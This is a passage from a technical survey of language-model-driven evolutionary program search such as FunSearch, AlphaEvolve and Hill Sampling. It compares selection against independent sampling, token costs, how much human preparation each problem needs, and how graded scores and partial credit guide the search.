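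On two of the nine problems, every method reached practically the same value, so those two provide little evidence about selection. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential conditioned sampling beat it on four and lost on three. Showing the model earlier programs therefore seems to have helped, but choosing those programs by score brought no clear advantage.

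These results come from a single ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because the experiments were expensive, so they could depend a lot on chance. In a separate test on circle packing, ShinkaEvolve reached its best result in only one of three runs with a similarly sparse prompt.

The largest gap in the comparison is on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres, both baselines found 438, and ShinkaEvolve found 402. Gideoni and colleagues list AlphaEvolve's results only for reference, because its budget is unknown and probably much higher, and because its users gave it more knowledge about the problems. Simple sampling on a $20 budget did not reproduce AlphaEvolve's result, but this does not show that selection produced it, since ShinkaEvolve also selects by score and did worse than both baselines.

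The pattern was similar in machine-learning competitions, where each method had 24 hours per task. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, on only 2 of 10 tasks, while sequential conditioned sampling did so on 6. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 of 10 difficult optimization tasks from programming contests, with 50 programs per task. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may have wasted attempts on small edits, or that building each program on earlier ones may have led it to pursue a poor approach.

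Selection also needs a score that measures quality reliably. In another experiment, the programs were scaffolds, which combine several language-model calls to answer mathematics competition questions. The usual procedure tests each scaffold three times on 30 questions, and luck strongly affects the result. The scaffolds that the search methods chose lost more than 10% in accuracy on new questions, while a majority vote over several answers lost about 5%. The searches had selected scaffolds partly for their luck. When the researchers retested promising candidates more thoroughly, independent sampling found a scaffold that held up on the new questions.

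### Evidence that feeding winners back helps

In an early comparison in 2023, FunSearch's developers removed evolution and drew all programs from the initial prompt, again looking for the admissible set I(15, 10). According to the supplement by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, none of the five runs without evolution found the full set, while two of five ordinary FunSearch runs did. That difference alone could easily be chance, but the ordinary runs also found larger sets on average. The researchers list evolution and the skeleton as the two most important parts of the system.

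Both sides of this comparison used about 2.5 million programs. FunSearch's prompts contain only two short functions, so each evolved program probably took little more compute than an independent one. The model's age is a bigger reservation, because Codey may have needed many steps to reach functions that a current model writes almost immediately.

Novikov and colleagues ran a similar test on AlphaEvolve in 2025. Without evolution, the system kept giving the model the same initial program to edit, and it did worse on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers.

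Beck and colleagues ran the cleanest test, because repeated editing and Hill Sampling differ only in which program the prompt contains. Both methods used the same model and the same number of responses on each problem: 12,800 for circle packing, 38,400 for sums and differences of sets, and 5,120 for Erdős' minimum-overlap problem. The researchers ran each method three times.

On circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores. On the Erdős problem, repeated editing did well on average, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling with 512 edits per round. On the sets problem, the methods did not differ significantly, and each had a run that reached the same top score. Hill Sampling found its best set in the second round. Selection kept the best program after that, but the model did not improve on it.

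The researchers then tried to improve Hill Sampling on the Erdős problem by adding parts of more elaborate systems. They kept several good programs instead of one, added random or unusual older programs, split the search into subpopulations, and showed the model the output of its code. None of these changes helped significantly, and each lowered the average result.

Selection also helped in an engineering task with a much smaller budget. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, searched for programs that divide a mobile-network cell's capacity between several services. Four services had guaranteed speeds, but the cell could not meet all four guarantees at once, and the services' signals faded at different times. A program had to decide which guarantees to meet and when to abandon one.

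In every run, Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed 64 programs. With prompting alone, it wrote all 64 independently. With evolution, it wrote 16 independently, then made 12 rounds of four edits, each starting from one of the four best programs. Over ten runs per method, prompting alone averaged 0.158 on new simulated conditions and evolution averaged 0.327. This difference is about twice its standard error, based on the reported spread between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Prompting alone gained little after the first few programs, while evolution kept improving. A hand-written rule scored 0.613.

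A simpler version of the task, with one guaranteed service, gave the same ordering. The best of 144 independently written programs scored 0.9054, the best fixed division of capacity scored 0.9300, and an evolved program scored 0.9398.

But the prompts for edits also contained the parent's score and a summary of its behaviour, such as how often each service missed its target, so some of the gain may have come from what the model learned from this feedback. The comparison also matched the number of programs, not their cost. Prompting alone could probably have made more than 64 draws for the same cost, although its flat curve suggests that the extra draws would have added little.

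### One long run or many short ones

A budget of 8,000 programs allows one run of 8,000 iterations or 40 runs of 200. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show in *Evolution or Illusion?* that this choice can change which method performs best. On five tasks, they compared OpenEvolve with two newer systems: EvoX, which changes its selection rule during a run, and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes. For each system and task, they made 40 independent runs of 200 iterations with GPT-5 mini.

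They could then work out the expected result of a smaller number of runs without repeating anything. Sort the best scores of n runs from lowest to highest, and call them M₁ to Mₙ. If someone picks k of these runs at random and keeps the best, the expected score is

Σⱼ Mⱼ · C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), with j running from k to n

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For run j to be the best of the chosen k, the other k − 1 must all come from the j − 1 runs below it. The fraction is the probability that this happens.

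On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud data centres, the order depended heavily on the number of runs:

| System | Expected score, 1 run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

The scores are in thousandths, and higher is better. EvoX was the worst choice for a single run but the best for 40 runs.

Such reversals happen when one system's results vary more from run to run than another's. Like the risky method in the training example, a system with a poor average can still produce the best single program if it gets enough tries.

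The best run length also varied. With a total of about 800 programs on PRISM, a task about allocating language models to servers, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations. OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 iterations, which is fairly close to independent sampling, the limiting case in which every run is one program long.

### What each program costs

Generating the same number of programs with two methods does not make their costs equal. Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and often several others, so it grows as the programs get longer. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in cost on the same three systems and five tasks in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*.

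OpenEvolve used about 23,000 tokens on average to produce one new program, EvoX 27,000 and AdaEvolve 34,000. An independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. On average, an evolved program took nearly six times as many tokens as an independent one. Matching the number of model calls does not remove this difference, because one call in an evolutionary run still used 3.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as one independent sample.

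After removing invalid programs that the scoring code had wrongly accepted, Oved and colleagues compared evolution with independent sampling at equal token cost. In 12 of the 15 pairs of a system and a task, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher, and in one of these independent sampling was slightly ahead. In the other three, evolution's best score was 23% to 28% higher. All three involved the Heilbronn problem, where the aim is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

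Evolution's average lead was 8.5% when both methods generated the same number of programs and 6.9% when they used the same number of tokens, a reduction of about a fifth. The lead was already small on most tasks, with 11 of the 15 pairs within 5% at equal numbers of programs. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that evolution's advantage largely vanishes when token use is equal.

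The change made little difference because independent sampling had almost stopped improving. The last doubling of its samples left the best score unchanged on circle packing and raised it by 1.4% on Heilbronn and by 3.6%, the largest gain, on Cloudcast. Evolution's scores were still rising when the comparison ended, so a larger budget would probably have widened its lead.

A lead of a few percent can also matter a great deal when the goal is to set a record. On circle packing, EvoX and AdaEvolve beat independent sampling by about 4% with the same token budget, while AlphaEvolve's record on that problem improved on the previous one by only 0.07%. Independent sampling is enough for someone who just needs a decent packing.

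The result also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by an average of 30% across the three computing tasks at equal token use, and by 53% to 59% on Cloudcast. With GPT-5 mini, the two approaches were nearly level on Cloudcast. A comparison in dollars would probably be somewhat more favorable to evolution than one in tokens, because providers usually charge less for text that a model reads than for text that it writes, and much of evolution's extra token use comes from longer prompts.

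### Replaying and tuning the programs in a run

Final scores do not show which steps of a run produced the gain. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examines 121 runs of OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA. Its dataset, EvoTrace, stores every program, prompt and score, so researchers can return to a point in a run and try a different step.

Each run had 100 iterations, but the chain of edits from the seed program to the best program was short, with a median length of six on mathematical tasks. Most iterations went to branches that contributed nothing to the final result.

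Selection could still matter in runs this short, because its effect adds up over the steps. Splitting 100 draws equally over six steps allows up to about 11 nats in total if every step brings an improvement, while a single batch of 100 allows at most 3.6.

To see whether improvements were repeatable, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which a run had found a new best program and, for each, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs usually ran without errors but almost never reproduced the original. In the median case, they reached 0.76 of the original score.

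Pelleriti and colleagues take this to mean that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the program is not. But a reply can score well by keeping most of the parent program, which was already in the prompt. If the parent had reached 0.90 of the new record, a reply at 0.76 of that record would be worse than its parent. The figure fits equally well with breakthroughs being lucky samples that the evaluator has to identify. In either case, the prompt contained earlier programs from the run, so the replay does not show what the model would have done without them.

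The researchers also asked how much of the later progress came from adjusting numerical constants. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model identify the constants in each one, typically about six, and suggest a range for them. They then tested 24 settings per program. The first eight were random, and the rest were chosen by Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to select the next values to try.

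This improved 22 of the 36 programs. In 15 cases the researchers also compared the tuned program with the final result of the evolutionary run it came from, and it matched or beat that result in 13. The most extreme case was a Heilbronn problem, where the run had finished at 0.521 and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

The result weakens the case for using a language model late in a mathematical run, but not the case for following the score, because Bayesian optimization also chooses by score and started from programs that evolution had already improved. Ferreira and colleagues had similarly found that classical optimizers were better than language models at choosing numerical settings. Unlike this kind of tuning, a language model can change the structure of a program.

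### Which parts of the loop earn their cost

Putting the best program so far into the next prompt is the best-supported part of the loop and also takes the least effort. It helps on problems such as circle packing, where many successive edits each bring a small gain. It may not be worth the trouble on problems where independent samples soon come close to the best result. Independent samples are also easy to run in parallel. In the mathematical tests by Gideoni and colleagues, the simple baselines took one to three hours per problem, and ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

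There is less evidence for large archives and elaborate rules for choosing parents. FunSearch did worse with one island than with ten, and none of its five single-island runs found the full admissible set. But that result is from 2023, and the additions that Beck and colleagues tested in 2026 did not help on the Erdős problem. Until someone finds a benefit with current models on more problems, a user would probably do better to start with Hill Sampling, make several runs, and use a numerical optimizer to set the constants.

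It is still unclear whether parents need to be chosen by score or whether the model benefits simply from seeing earlier programs. Hill Sampling adds both features to independent sampling, so comparing the two methods can't separate their effects. Sequential conditioned sampling uses random parents, but these tests compared it only with complete evolutionary systems that differed from it in many other ways.

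A direct test of selection would compare two versions of the same loop, with the same model, task description, starting program and number of earlier programs in each prompt. One version would use the highest-scoring programs as parents, and the other would choose parents at random from the programs that ran. Neither would show the model any scores. The test would need dozens of runs per version, equal spending, and tasks chosen in advance, and each version would have to run until it stopped improving. If the version with selection clearly did better, the scores would be guiding the search. A third version could select the lowest-scoring valid programs, with the prompt unchanged, to see whether selection can also lower the scores.

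## What people supply for each new problem

In the tests of selection, every method worked on a problem that people had already prepared, so the results can't show how much the preparation contributed. People usually have to redo much of this preparation when the target changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, but it is very slow. The researchers wanted faster versions of its basic routines on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The table compares their preparation for one routine with what FunSearch's developers supplied for cap sets.

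| What people supply | Cap sets (FunSearch) | Encryption routine (AlphaEvolve) |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | A function ranks vectors, and the ranking determines a set | A rewritten routine must give the same output as the old one |
| Skeleton | The greedy procedure | The library code that the search may not change |
| Seed program | A function that always returns 0 | An expert-written routine that was already fast |
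| Prompt | One line about large cap sets and a description of what a priority is for | The model's role, the algorithm, the chip and a pool of possible optimizations |
| Evaluator | Checks the set and counts its vectors | Checks correctness and security, then times the routine on a real chip |
| Test inputs | One or more dimensions n | Random data, encrypted before the test and decrypted after it |

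The score was the simplest part of the encryption project, since it was just the negative of the running time. Making sure that a fast program was also correct and secure took much more code. In 24 hours on 100 chips, the search cut the time of one central operation from 10 to 4 milliseconds and made two others 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. A programmer still has to review the winning program before it goes into the library, because Gorantala and colleagues know of no automatic way to confirm that it does the same thing as the original.

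The two projects differ in all six rows, although they use much the same loop. Few researchers have changed one row at a time, but there is some evidence of how much each one contributes.

### The skeleton

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the skeleton on the admissible set I(15, 10). The model normally writes only `priority`, but in this test it had to write code that outputs the whole ordered list of vectors. The usual greedy procedure then took that list as input.

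None of the five runs found the full set, compared with two of five for ordinary FunSearch, and the sets were smaller on average. The researchers call this version "W/O Skeleton", but people had still written the greedy procedure, which gives partial credit, and limited the search to symmetric sets. The model took over only the listing and sorting. One likely reason for the worse results is that a program that writes the whole list can omit or repeat vectors, unlike a function that ranks one vector at a time.

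People can also improve a skeleton by reading what the search has produced. The symmetry that Ellenberg noticed came from an earlier search for I(12, 7), where the skeleton allowed any admissible set. Three of five runs found a full set, and certain rearrangements of the digits left all three sets unchanged. Fewer than 1% of full I(12, 7) sets have this symmetry, and the score, which counted only a set's members, did not reward it.

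The search was already useful before anyone imposed this symmetry, because the I(12, 7) runs had all beaten the earlier lower bound on how fast cap sets grow.

### The formulation

The clearest measurement of a formulation's value comes from the uncertainty inequality, one of the problems in the AlphaEvolve white paper. It concerns a function f, symmetric about zero, and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Both must be negative at zero and stop being negative far away from it. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The inequality is

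A(f) · A(f̂) ≥ C

for some positive constant C, so the two distances cannot both be very small. Squeezing f towards zero doesn't help, because it stretches f̂ by the same factor. Nobody knows the largest C for which this holds, but every suitable function gives an upper limit on it, namely its own product of the two distances. The task is to find a function with a small product.

Each program returns a list of numbers, which the evaluator turns into a function of a particular type. Using a formulation from an earlier mathematical paper, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues also got 0.3521 with ShinkaEvolve and with both of their simple baselines. They then rewrote the formulation to cover a larger class of functions and make it easier to optimize. With the new formulation and the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482.

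Changing the formulation therefore improved the result about 20 times as much as the search had under the old one. This strongly supports the view that the competence comes from the people who set up the problem, but the example favours that view because every method had stopped at the same value, which suggests that the formulation was limiting them. On the problem about sums and differences of sets, the three methods ended between 1.110 and 1.124, while AlphaEvolve reached 1.158. A better search or more computing could still help on that problem without a new formulation.

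Both evaluators measured the same product, so the goal stayed the same after the change. A disappointing result on a new goal may therefore come from the formulation rather than the search.

People also choose what the evolved program should do. For kissing numbers, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that AlphaEvolve did better when it evolved a time-limited search along with the current arrangement of points than when it had to produce an arrangement directly. Georgiev and colleagues likewise got much better results from evolving search programs than from asking for constructions.

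### Prompts and expert advice

Gideoni and colleagues also tested whether the hints in ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing help, such as "consider strategic placement of circles at square corners and edges". All three runs with the hints reached the published result, compared with one of three runs with a sparse prompt and the same starting program and settings. The test is suggestive at best, because even if the prompt made no difference, both of the two failures would occur with the sparse prompt 20% of the time.

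Similarly, when Novikov and colleagues removed the background information from AlphaEvolve's prompts, its results got worse on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers.

In the study of 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues report that insightful expert advice "almost always" led to significantly better results, and that AlphaEvolve did much better when its user was an expert on the particular problem. They base this on their experience, without a controlled comparison, but their work on Nikodym sets supports it. Telling the system that a better size was possible had been enough to change the result on that problem. In another experiment on the same problem, they gave the system the mathematical idea through hints from a published paper and asked it to reproduce the paper's complicated construction in code. The search produced working code after a few hundred iterations and slightly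 improved the construction.

However, Georgiev and colleagues observed that AlphaEvolve keeps the gist of whatever advice it receives, so bad advice can do harm. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, found an example when they applied OpenEvolve to computer systems research. Hints about batching led the search to poor designs for ordering database transactions. Without them, it found a policy that was 30% faster. They think hints would have prevented many wasted iterations in a different task, balancing load between processors. They recommend trying several prompts with different amounts of guidance.

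Customers of the commercial AlphaEvolve get more general instructions. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* recommends that they supply a precise mathematical formulation and the key constraints, which the system inserts into every prompt.

### Seed programs and test inputs

When Beck and colleagues removed both the initial instructions and the initial code for circle packing, Hill Sampling still reached the same best score. On Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, they removed the initial code, and the results were the worst of all the methods they compared. They used different language models for the two problems, which may explain some of the difference.

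The search budgets differed greatly, which may explain why the circle-packing result seems to contradict the ShinkaEvolve test. ShinkaEvolve's runs typically contain a few hundred programs, while these Hill Sampling runs had 12,800 model responses each. On this problem, hints may mainly reduce the number of samples needed, so a long enough search would do just as well without them. Beck and colleagues also kept the evaluation code in the prompt, so the model could read an exact definition of the goal even in the runs with "no initial information".

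A better seed program does not always lead to a better result. Cheng and colleagues evolved policies for running jobs cheaply on spare cloud machines, which are not always available. Starting from a simple greedy rule gave better results than starting from a stronger published policy, which they think restricted the search. On another task, the published program already gave nearly the best results but was slow, and about 100 iterations made it three times as fast with no loss of quality. A strong seed seems to suit a user who wants a more efficient version of an existing design, as in the encryption project, while a simple one leaves more room for a new design.

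AlphaEvolve got most of its matrix results from a simple starting program, though this was already a working optimizer with a standard method for improving its answers. For some matrix sizes, Novikov and colleagues got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program. The starting program in Google's circle-packing tutorial is much more basic and only places the circles in concentric rings.

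The result depends on the choice of test inputs as well as the scoring rule. When Cheng and colleagues tested programs on only one pattern of machine availability, the winning programs did worse on other patterns. Georgiev and colleagues found that working on related problems together helped, for example by varying the number of points and the dimension in one experiment. But when they wanted a program that worked for every size, they got better results by showing AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small sizes.

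### How much work people put in

A new target can take from a few minutes to several months of people's time. Georgiev and colleagues reported an average of up to a few hours, but they already knew the system well and say they became better at prompting it with practice.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how Google DeepMind researchers spent nine months designing a new interface for AlphaEvolve with mathematicians and machine-learning researchers inside the company. These experts needed many months to find workable constraints and scores. A typical difficulty was that a sensible mathematical request, such as a new lower bound for kissing numbers in 24 dimensions, did not suit the way AlphaEvolve searches.

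The researchers then gave the interface to 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe for three months. Some rarely wrote code, while others were proficient in Python. Each had a 45-minute introduction, in which the team helped them formulate a first question. They then worked on problems of their own choice. The researchers logged every experiment, read the discussions in a shared channel and interviewed the participants after three to four weeks of use. Two researchers independently looked for recurring patterns in the interviews and messages.

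The participants ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 16 per person per week, which led to several published papers. They rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. Most began with a short description, tested the setup, and stopped and changed several short runs before starting one that lasted days. Along the way, they changed scores and penalties, added constraints, and often worked out more precisely what they wanted. The researchers call this process "intentmaking" because users discover part of their goal by watching what the system does with an imperfect version of it.

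This took more work than entering a finished goal as a score. The number of experiments may overstate the effort, however, because participants had no strict limits on computing and could try things casually. The study has no comparison group and does not measure working hours. The participants could also ask AlphaEvolve's developers for help, which most users cannot do.

Cheng and colleagues asked 31 doctoral students in computer systems how they divide their research time. Designing algorithms took 21.5% and evaluating them 20.1%. The search automates these two stages, but people still choose the problem, build the test environment and write the paper, which together took more than half of the time. The figures are estimates by students at one university, and the balance is probably different in mathematics, where an evaluator may need only a few lines of code.

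### Classical solvers also need preparation

A defender of the evaluator view can reply that classical optimization also needs human preparation. To use the solver CP-SAT, a person defines the problem's variables and writes each requirement as a constraint on them. The solver then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried CP-SAT on five admissible sets of increasing size. For each set and each way of writing the constraints, they ran 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours, which is more than 51,000 hours of computing.

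| Method | I(9, 5) | I(10, 6) | I(11, 7) | I(12, 7) | I(15, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-SAT, plain constraints | yes | no | no | no | no |
| CP-SAT, extra handcrafted constraints | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| FunSearch, no symmetry imposed | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| FunSearch, symmetry imposed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The extra constraints came from mathematicians who had studied smaller sets and added what they called "a healthy dose of educated guesswork". In both methods, people looked at small solutions, guessed a pattern and used it to narrow the search for larger ones. FunSearch needed less of this help, but its developers made the comparison, and they did not give CP-SAT the symmetry they had found through FunSearch, which might have helped the solver get further.

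For other problems, a solver is the better choice. Cheng and colleagues expect program search to be less effective on problems that people can write directly as an integer linear program, a standard form with whole-number variables that existing solvers accept. Solvers can sometimes also prove that no better answer exists.

Like a classical solver, program search needs new preparation for a different kind of problem. Replacing a solver's objective is easy only after someone has modelled the problem, and a different problem needs a different model. In program search, the autocorrelation problems could share most of one setup because they were closely related, while an encryption routine and a cap set share almost nothing. The need for preparation therefore doesn't by itself make program search harder to retarget than a solver. The added difficulty is that some of the preparation consists of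 written descriptions and advice, which can keep directing the model towards the old goal after the score has changed.

### Letting language models draft the setup

Another reply is that language models can now do much of this preparation. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues recommended using them to draft prompts and seed programs. The interface in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* goes further, with an assistant that writes the problem statement, seed program and evaluator from a short description. The user then runs a quick test, and a second assistant looks for known flaws before the compute-intensive search begins.

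This was a real help to people who seldom program. One participant said that without it they "would have never really gotten anywhere". But in internal tests, the users' descriptions and the drafts were not always fully correct at the first attempt. Often the description had left out details the assistant needed. The researchers also acknowledge that they have limited evidence of how well these tools work.

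The assistant's skill comes partly from human preparation, because its instructions contain what the internal experts had learned about making problems suitable for AlphaEvolve, such as the better way to set up kissing numbers. Every later user benefits from those months of work, so the average human effort per problem falls as more people use the system. The instructions are likely to help less with a problem unlike any the experts had tried.

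Google offers its customers similar help. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes six sets of instructions that a customer's coding assistant can use to set up and run a search, including one for designing experiments. The instructions work only with Python, and Google has tested them only on searches that change one block of code at a time.

When the system drafts the evaluator, people check it instead of writing it. One mathematician in the study kept the first description short because it was "easier to see what it guessed and then try and correct it". This works only if the user can recognise a wrong guess. A mathematician can often do so from a picture of the construction, but people who could not have written a security test for encryption may miss an error in it.

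## Scores with and without partial credit

An evaluator that recognises a finished solution may still be of little use to the search, which also depends on how earlier programs score. A *graded score* ranks failed or partial solutions, whereas a pass-or-fail evaluator gives them all the same result. The cap set score is graded, because a set of 400 vectors beats a set of 300 even if neither is a record. If `evaluate` had returned 1 for sets of at least 512 vectors and 0 for the rest, every program in the archive would have tied at 0 until one reached the record, and selection could not have favoured the programs that found larger sets.

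### Ten improvements in one jump or in ten steps

Suppose a solution differs from the seed program by ten improvements, and the model makes each one with probability 1/100 per draw, independently of the others. With a pass-or-fail score, a single draw has to contain all ten, which has probability (1/100)¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The average wait is therefore 10²⁰ draws, or about 270 billion years at a million samples a day, which is roughly FunSearch's pace.

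If the evaluator rewards each improvement and the archive keeps it, the search can find them one at a time, as in the earlier example with three changes. Finding all ten then takes about 1,000 draws. If the improvements can come in any order, it takes about 290, because the first success can be any of the ten and takes about 10 draws.

This saving is possible only if a program can contain some of the improvements without the others and each improvement raises the score on its own. The table shows what happens if the score rises only when a whole group of improvements is in place and the search does not keep partly completed groups.

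| Improvements needed to raise the score | Average number of draws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |
| 2 | 5 × 100² = 50,000 |
| 5 | 2 × 100⁵ = 20 billion |
| 10 (pass or fail) | 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ |

Between rises in the score, the search is on a plateau, where useful and useless changes get the same score. A search that accepts ties, as Hill Sampling does, may by luck keep one of two changes that are needed together, but the score does not distinguish that program from others that tie with it. A misleading score is worse, because if the first of the two changes lowers the score, a search that keeps only the best program discards it. An archive that also keeps unusual programs is more likely to retain it.

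The calculation also assumes that the model's chance of improving a program stays the same, which is optimistic. *SPLICE* (2026) reports a search for better prompts in which 11 of 12 proposals beat their parent at the second step. From the third step on, at most 3 of 12 did, and after the sixth step usually none did. If the chance starts at 1/100 and halves after each improvement, ten improvements take about 102,000 draws, roughly a hundred times as many as with a constant chance but still far fewer than a single jump would take.

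### Plateaus in real runs

A numerical score can still fail to guide a search. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes a ShinkaEvolve run on a mathematical constant. Each program had to contain a proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and the aim was to certify a higher value than the published 0.3554. Of 103 programs, 88 certified exactly that value and the other 15 failed. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, made cosmetic edits but no changes to the structure of the proof. The run was short, and a longer one might have found a higher value.

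Other searches leave their plateaus, often suddenly. In a case study of the server-allocation task PRISM, *SeaEvo* (2026) reports that scores stayed near 26 for the first 60 generations, while all the programs used much the same method. A program with a different kind of search then scored 78, and later generations modified its method without finding that configuration again. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) also found that improvements were often sudden. In such cases, the decisive change probably came more from the model's proposal than from a gradual rise in the score.

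### Which problems suited FunSearch

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote in 2023 that FunSearch works best on problems with an efficient evaluator, a "rich" score that measures improvements instead of giving a binary signal, and a skeleton with a separate part to evolve. They excluded writing mathematical proofs because they saw no clear way to provide a rich enough score.

They contrasted this with MAX-SAT. A MAX-SAT problem gives a list of clauses, such as "x is true or y is false", and the aim is to set the variables so that as many clauses as possible hold. The number of satisfied clauses is an obvious score. The related problem SAT is pass-or-fail because it asks for a setting that satisfies every clause, but a user can still score attempts with the MAX-SAT count. That count may mislead, since a setting that breaks only one clause can differ in most of its variables from every setting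 that satisfies them all.

### Ways to give partial credit

The greedy skeleton for cap sets makes almost every output valid. FunSearch's skeleton for online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time, makes every packing valid by passing the evolved function only the bins with enough room for the current item. The score therefore depends only on the number of bins used.

Another method is to let programs break a rule but subtract a penalty from their score. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a large set of whole numbers up to N such that, for any members a and b, ab + 1 is divisible by a square larger than 1. The score was the set's share of the numbers up to N, minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. Since the share is never more than 1, a single bad pair makes the score zero or less. A positive score therefore means the set is valid, and negative scores still rank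 the invalid sets. AlphaEvolve easily found the best known construction, the numbers that leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25.

Strict rejection can also work if the model finds valid solutions easily. When AlphaEvolve packed smaller squares into a unit square, any invalid arrangement scored minus infinity. AlphaEvolve still matched the best known result for seven numbers of squares between 10 and 50, though not for some larger numbers.

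When a target consists of many requirements, a program can receive credit for each one it meets. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, used AlphaEvolve on Rota's basis conjecture. The conjecture states that if each row of a square grid of vectors is a basis (a minimal set from which one can build every vector in the space), then one can always reorder the vectors within each row so that every column is a basis too. Complete success was rare, so Bérczi also rewarded partial progress, such as a larger number of columns that are bases. Bérczi writes that without such scores, program search tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes. This judgement is based on about ten runs on each of three problems, without a controlled comparison.

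Staged tests can give partial credit if the score records how many stages a program passes, although AlphaEvolve uses its stages mainly to reduce computation. A language model can grade qualities that are hard to put into code. *FormalEvolve* (2026) translates informal mathematical claims into Lean. Its translations should compile, which software can check, and mean the same as the original claims, which is a matter of judgement.

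More detailed scoring also helps people find mistakes in the evaluator. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports that logs of rule violations and plateaus let people notice when a perfect score came only from weak tests.

### Touching cylinders

One problem in the study of 67 asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. There are 21 pairs, and two cylinders touch exactly when the distance between their axes is 2. An obvious score is the number of touching pairs. Georgiev and colleagues instead minimised

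Σ (2 − d)²

where d is the distance between two axes and the sum covers all pairs. The sum is zero only if every pair touches.

Suppose every distance is off by 0.5, and a new program reduces each error to 0.1. No pair touches before or after the change, so the count of touching pairs stays at zero. The sum of squared errors falls from 21 × 0.25 = 5.25 to 21 × 0.01 = 0.21, so the search keeps the new program. If the score were the count, a program would have to bring at least one pair into exact contact before the search could favour it.

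AlphaEvolve reduced the sum to about 10⁻²³ in two hours, which leaves typical errors of around a trillionth of a radius. Mathematicians had already used months of computing to prove that an exact solution exists, which this approximation does not prove. Georgiev and colleagues say the continuous score made the search faster and more successful, but they give no figures for the count. The benefit may also have arisen inside the evolved programs, because these were themselves search procedures and a smooth sum is easier for them to minimise too.

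With eight cylinders, the sum did not fall below 0.003, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.01. Although this error is small, an exact solution probably does not exist, because the cylinders can vary in only 26 independent ways and have to meet 28 conditions.

A similar problem asks for 2^(k−2) + 1 points that contain no convex polygon with k corners, and the score was the number of such polygons. For every k up to 8, the lowest count AlphaEvolve reached was one. A graded score ranks attempts but doesn't show whether success, here a count of zero, is possible. Mathematicians have proved that it is impossible for k = 4, 5 and 6, so in those cases the search had already reached the optimum.

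### Partial credit for proofs

*ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) grades unfinished proofs, which FunSearch's developers had no way to do. The model breaks a theorem into smaller goals, and Lean checks that proofs of these goals would together prove the theorem. A proved goal is worth 1, and an open goal that the model has not broken down is worth 0. Any other goal is worth the average of its parts, or the highest such average if the model has broken it down in several ways. The score is the value of the theorem itself.

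For example, suppose a theorem has three parts, and the model has proved the first, half of the second and none of the third. The score is (1 + ½ + 0) / 3 = ½, whereas a pass-or-fail evaluator would return 0. The score reaches 1 only when the whole proof is complete. It can still be misleading, because a model could split a theorem into nine trivial parts and one as hard as the original. Proving the nine would bring the score to 0.9 without any real progress.

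Claude Opus 4.8 solved an average of 3.3% of the problems on three benchmarks when given 16 independent attempts per theorem. ProofEvolve solved 57.8% with the same model. Five other systems that used this model on matched budgets solved between 25.7% and 50.5%, so most of the gain is possible without ProofEvolve's partial-credit score.

ProofEvolve also stores proved results for reuse and gives the model Lean's error messages so that it can repair failed steps. On 60 olympiad-level problems, it solved 32 on average. It solved 14 without reuse, 11 without breaking goals down, and 9 without repair. Ye and colleagues did not test a version with a pass-or-fail score. The large effect of repair suggests that much of the useful feedback reached the model through the prompt rather than through selection.

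*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) evolves the tools that language models use to write proofs in Rocq, another proof language. A strong model proposes one new feature at a time, and the system keeps it only if smaller models then prove more of a fixed set of theorems. Each proof passes or fails, but the share that pass is a graded score, so individual proofs don't need partial credit.

### Partial credit for puzzles

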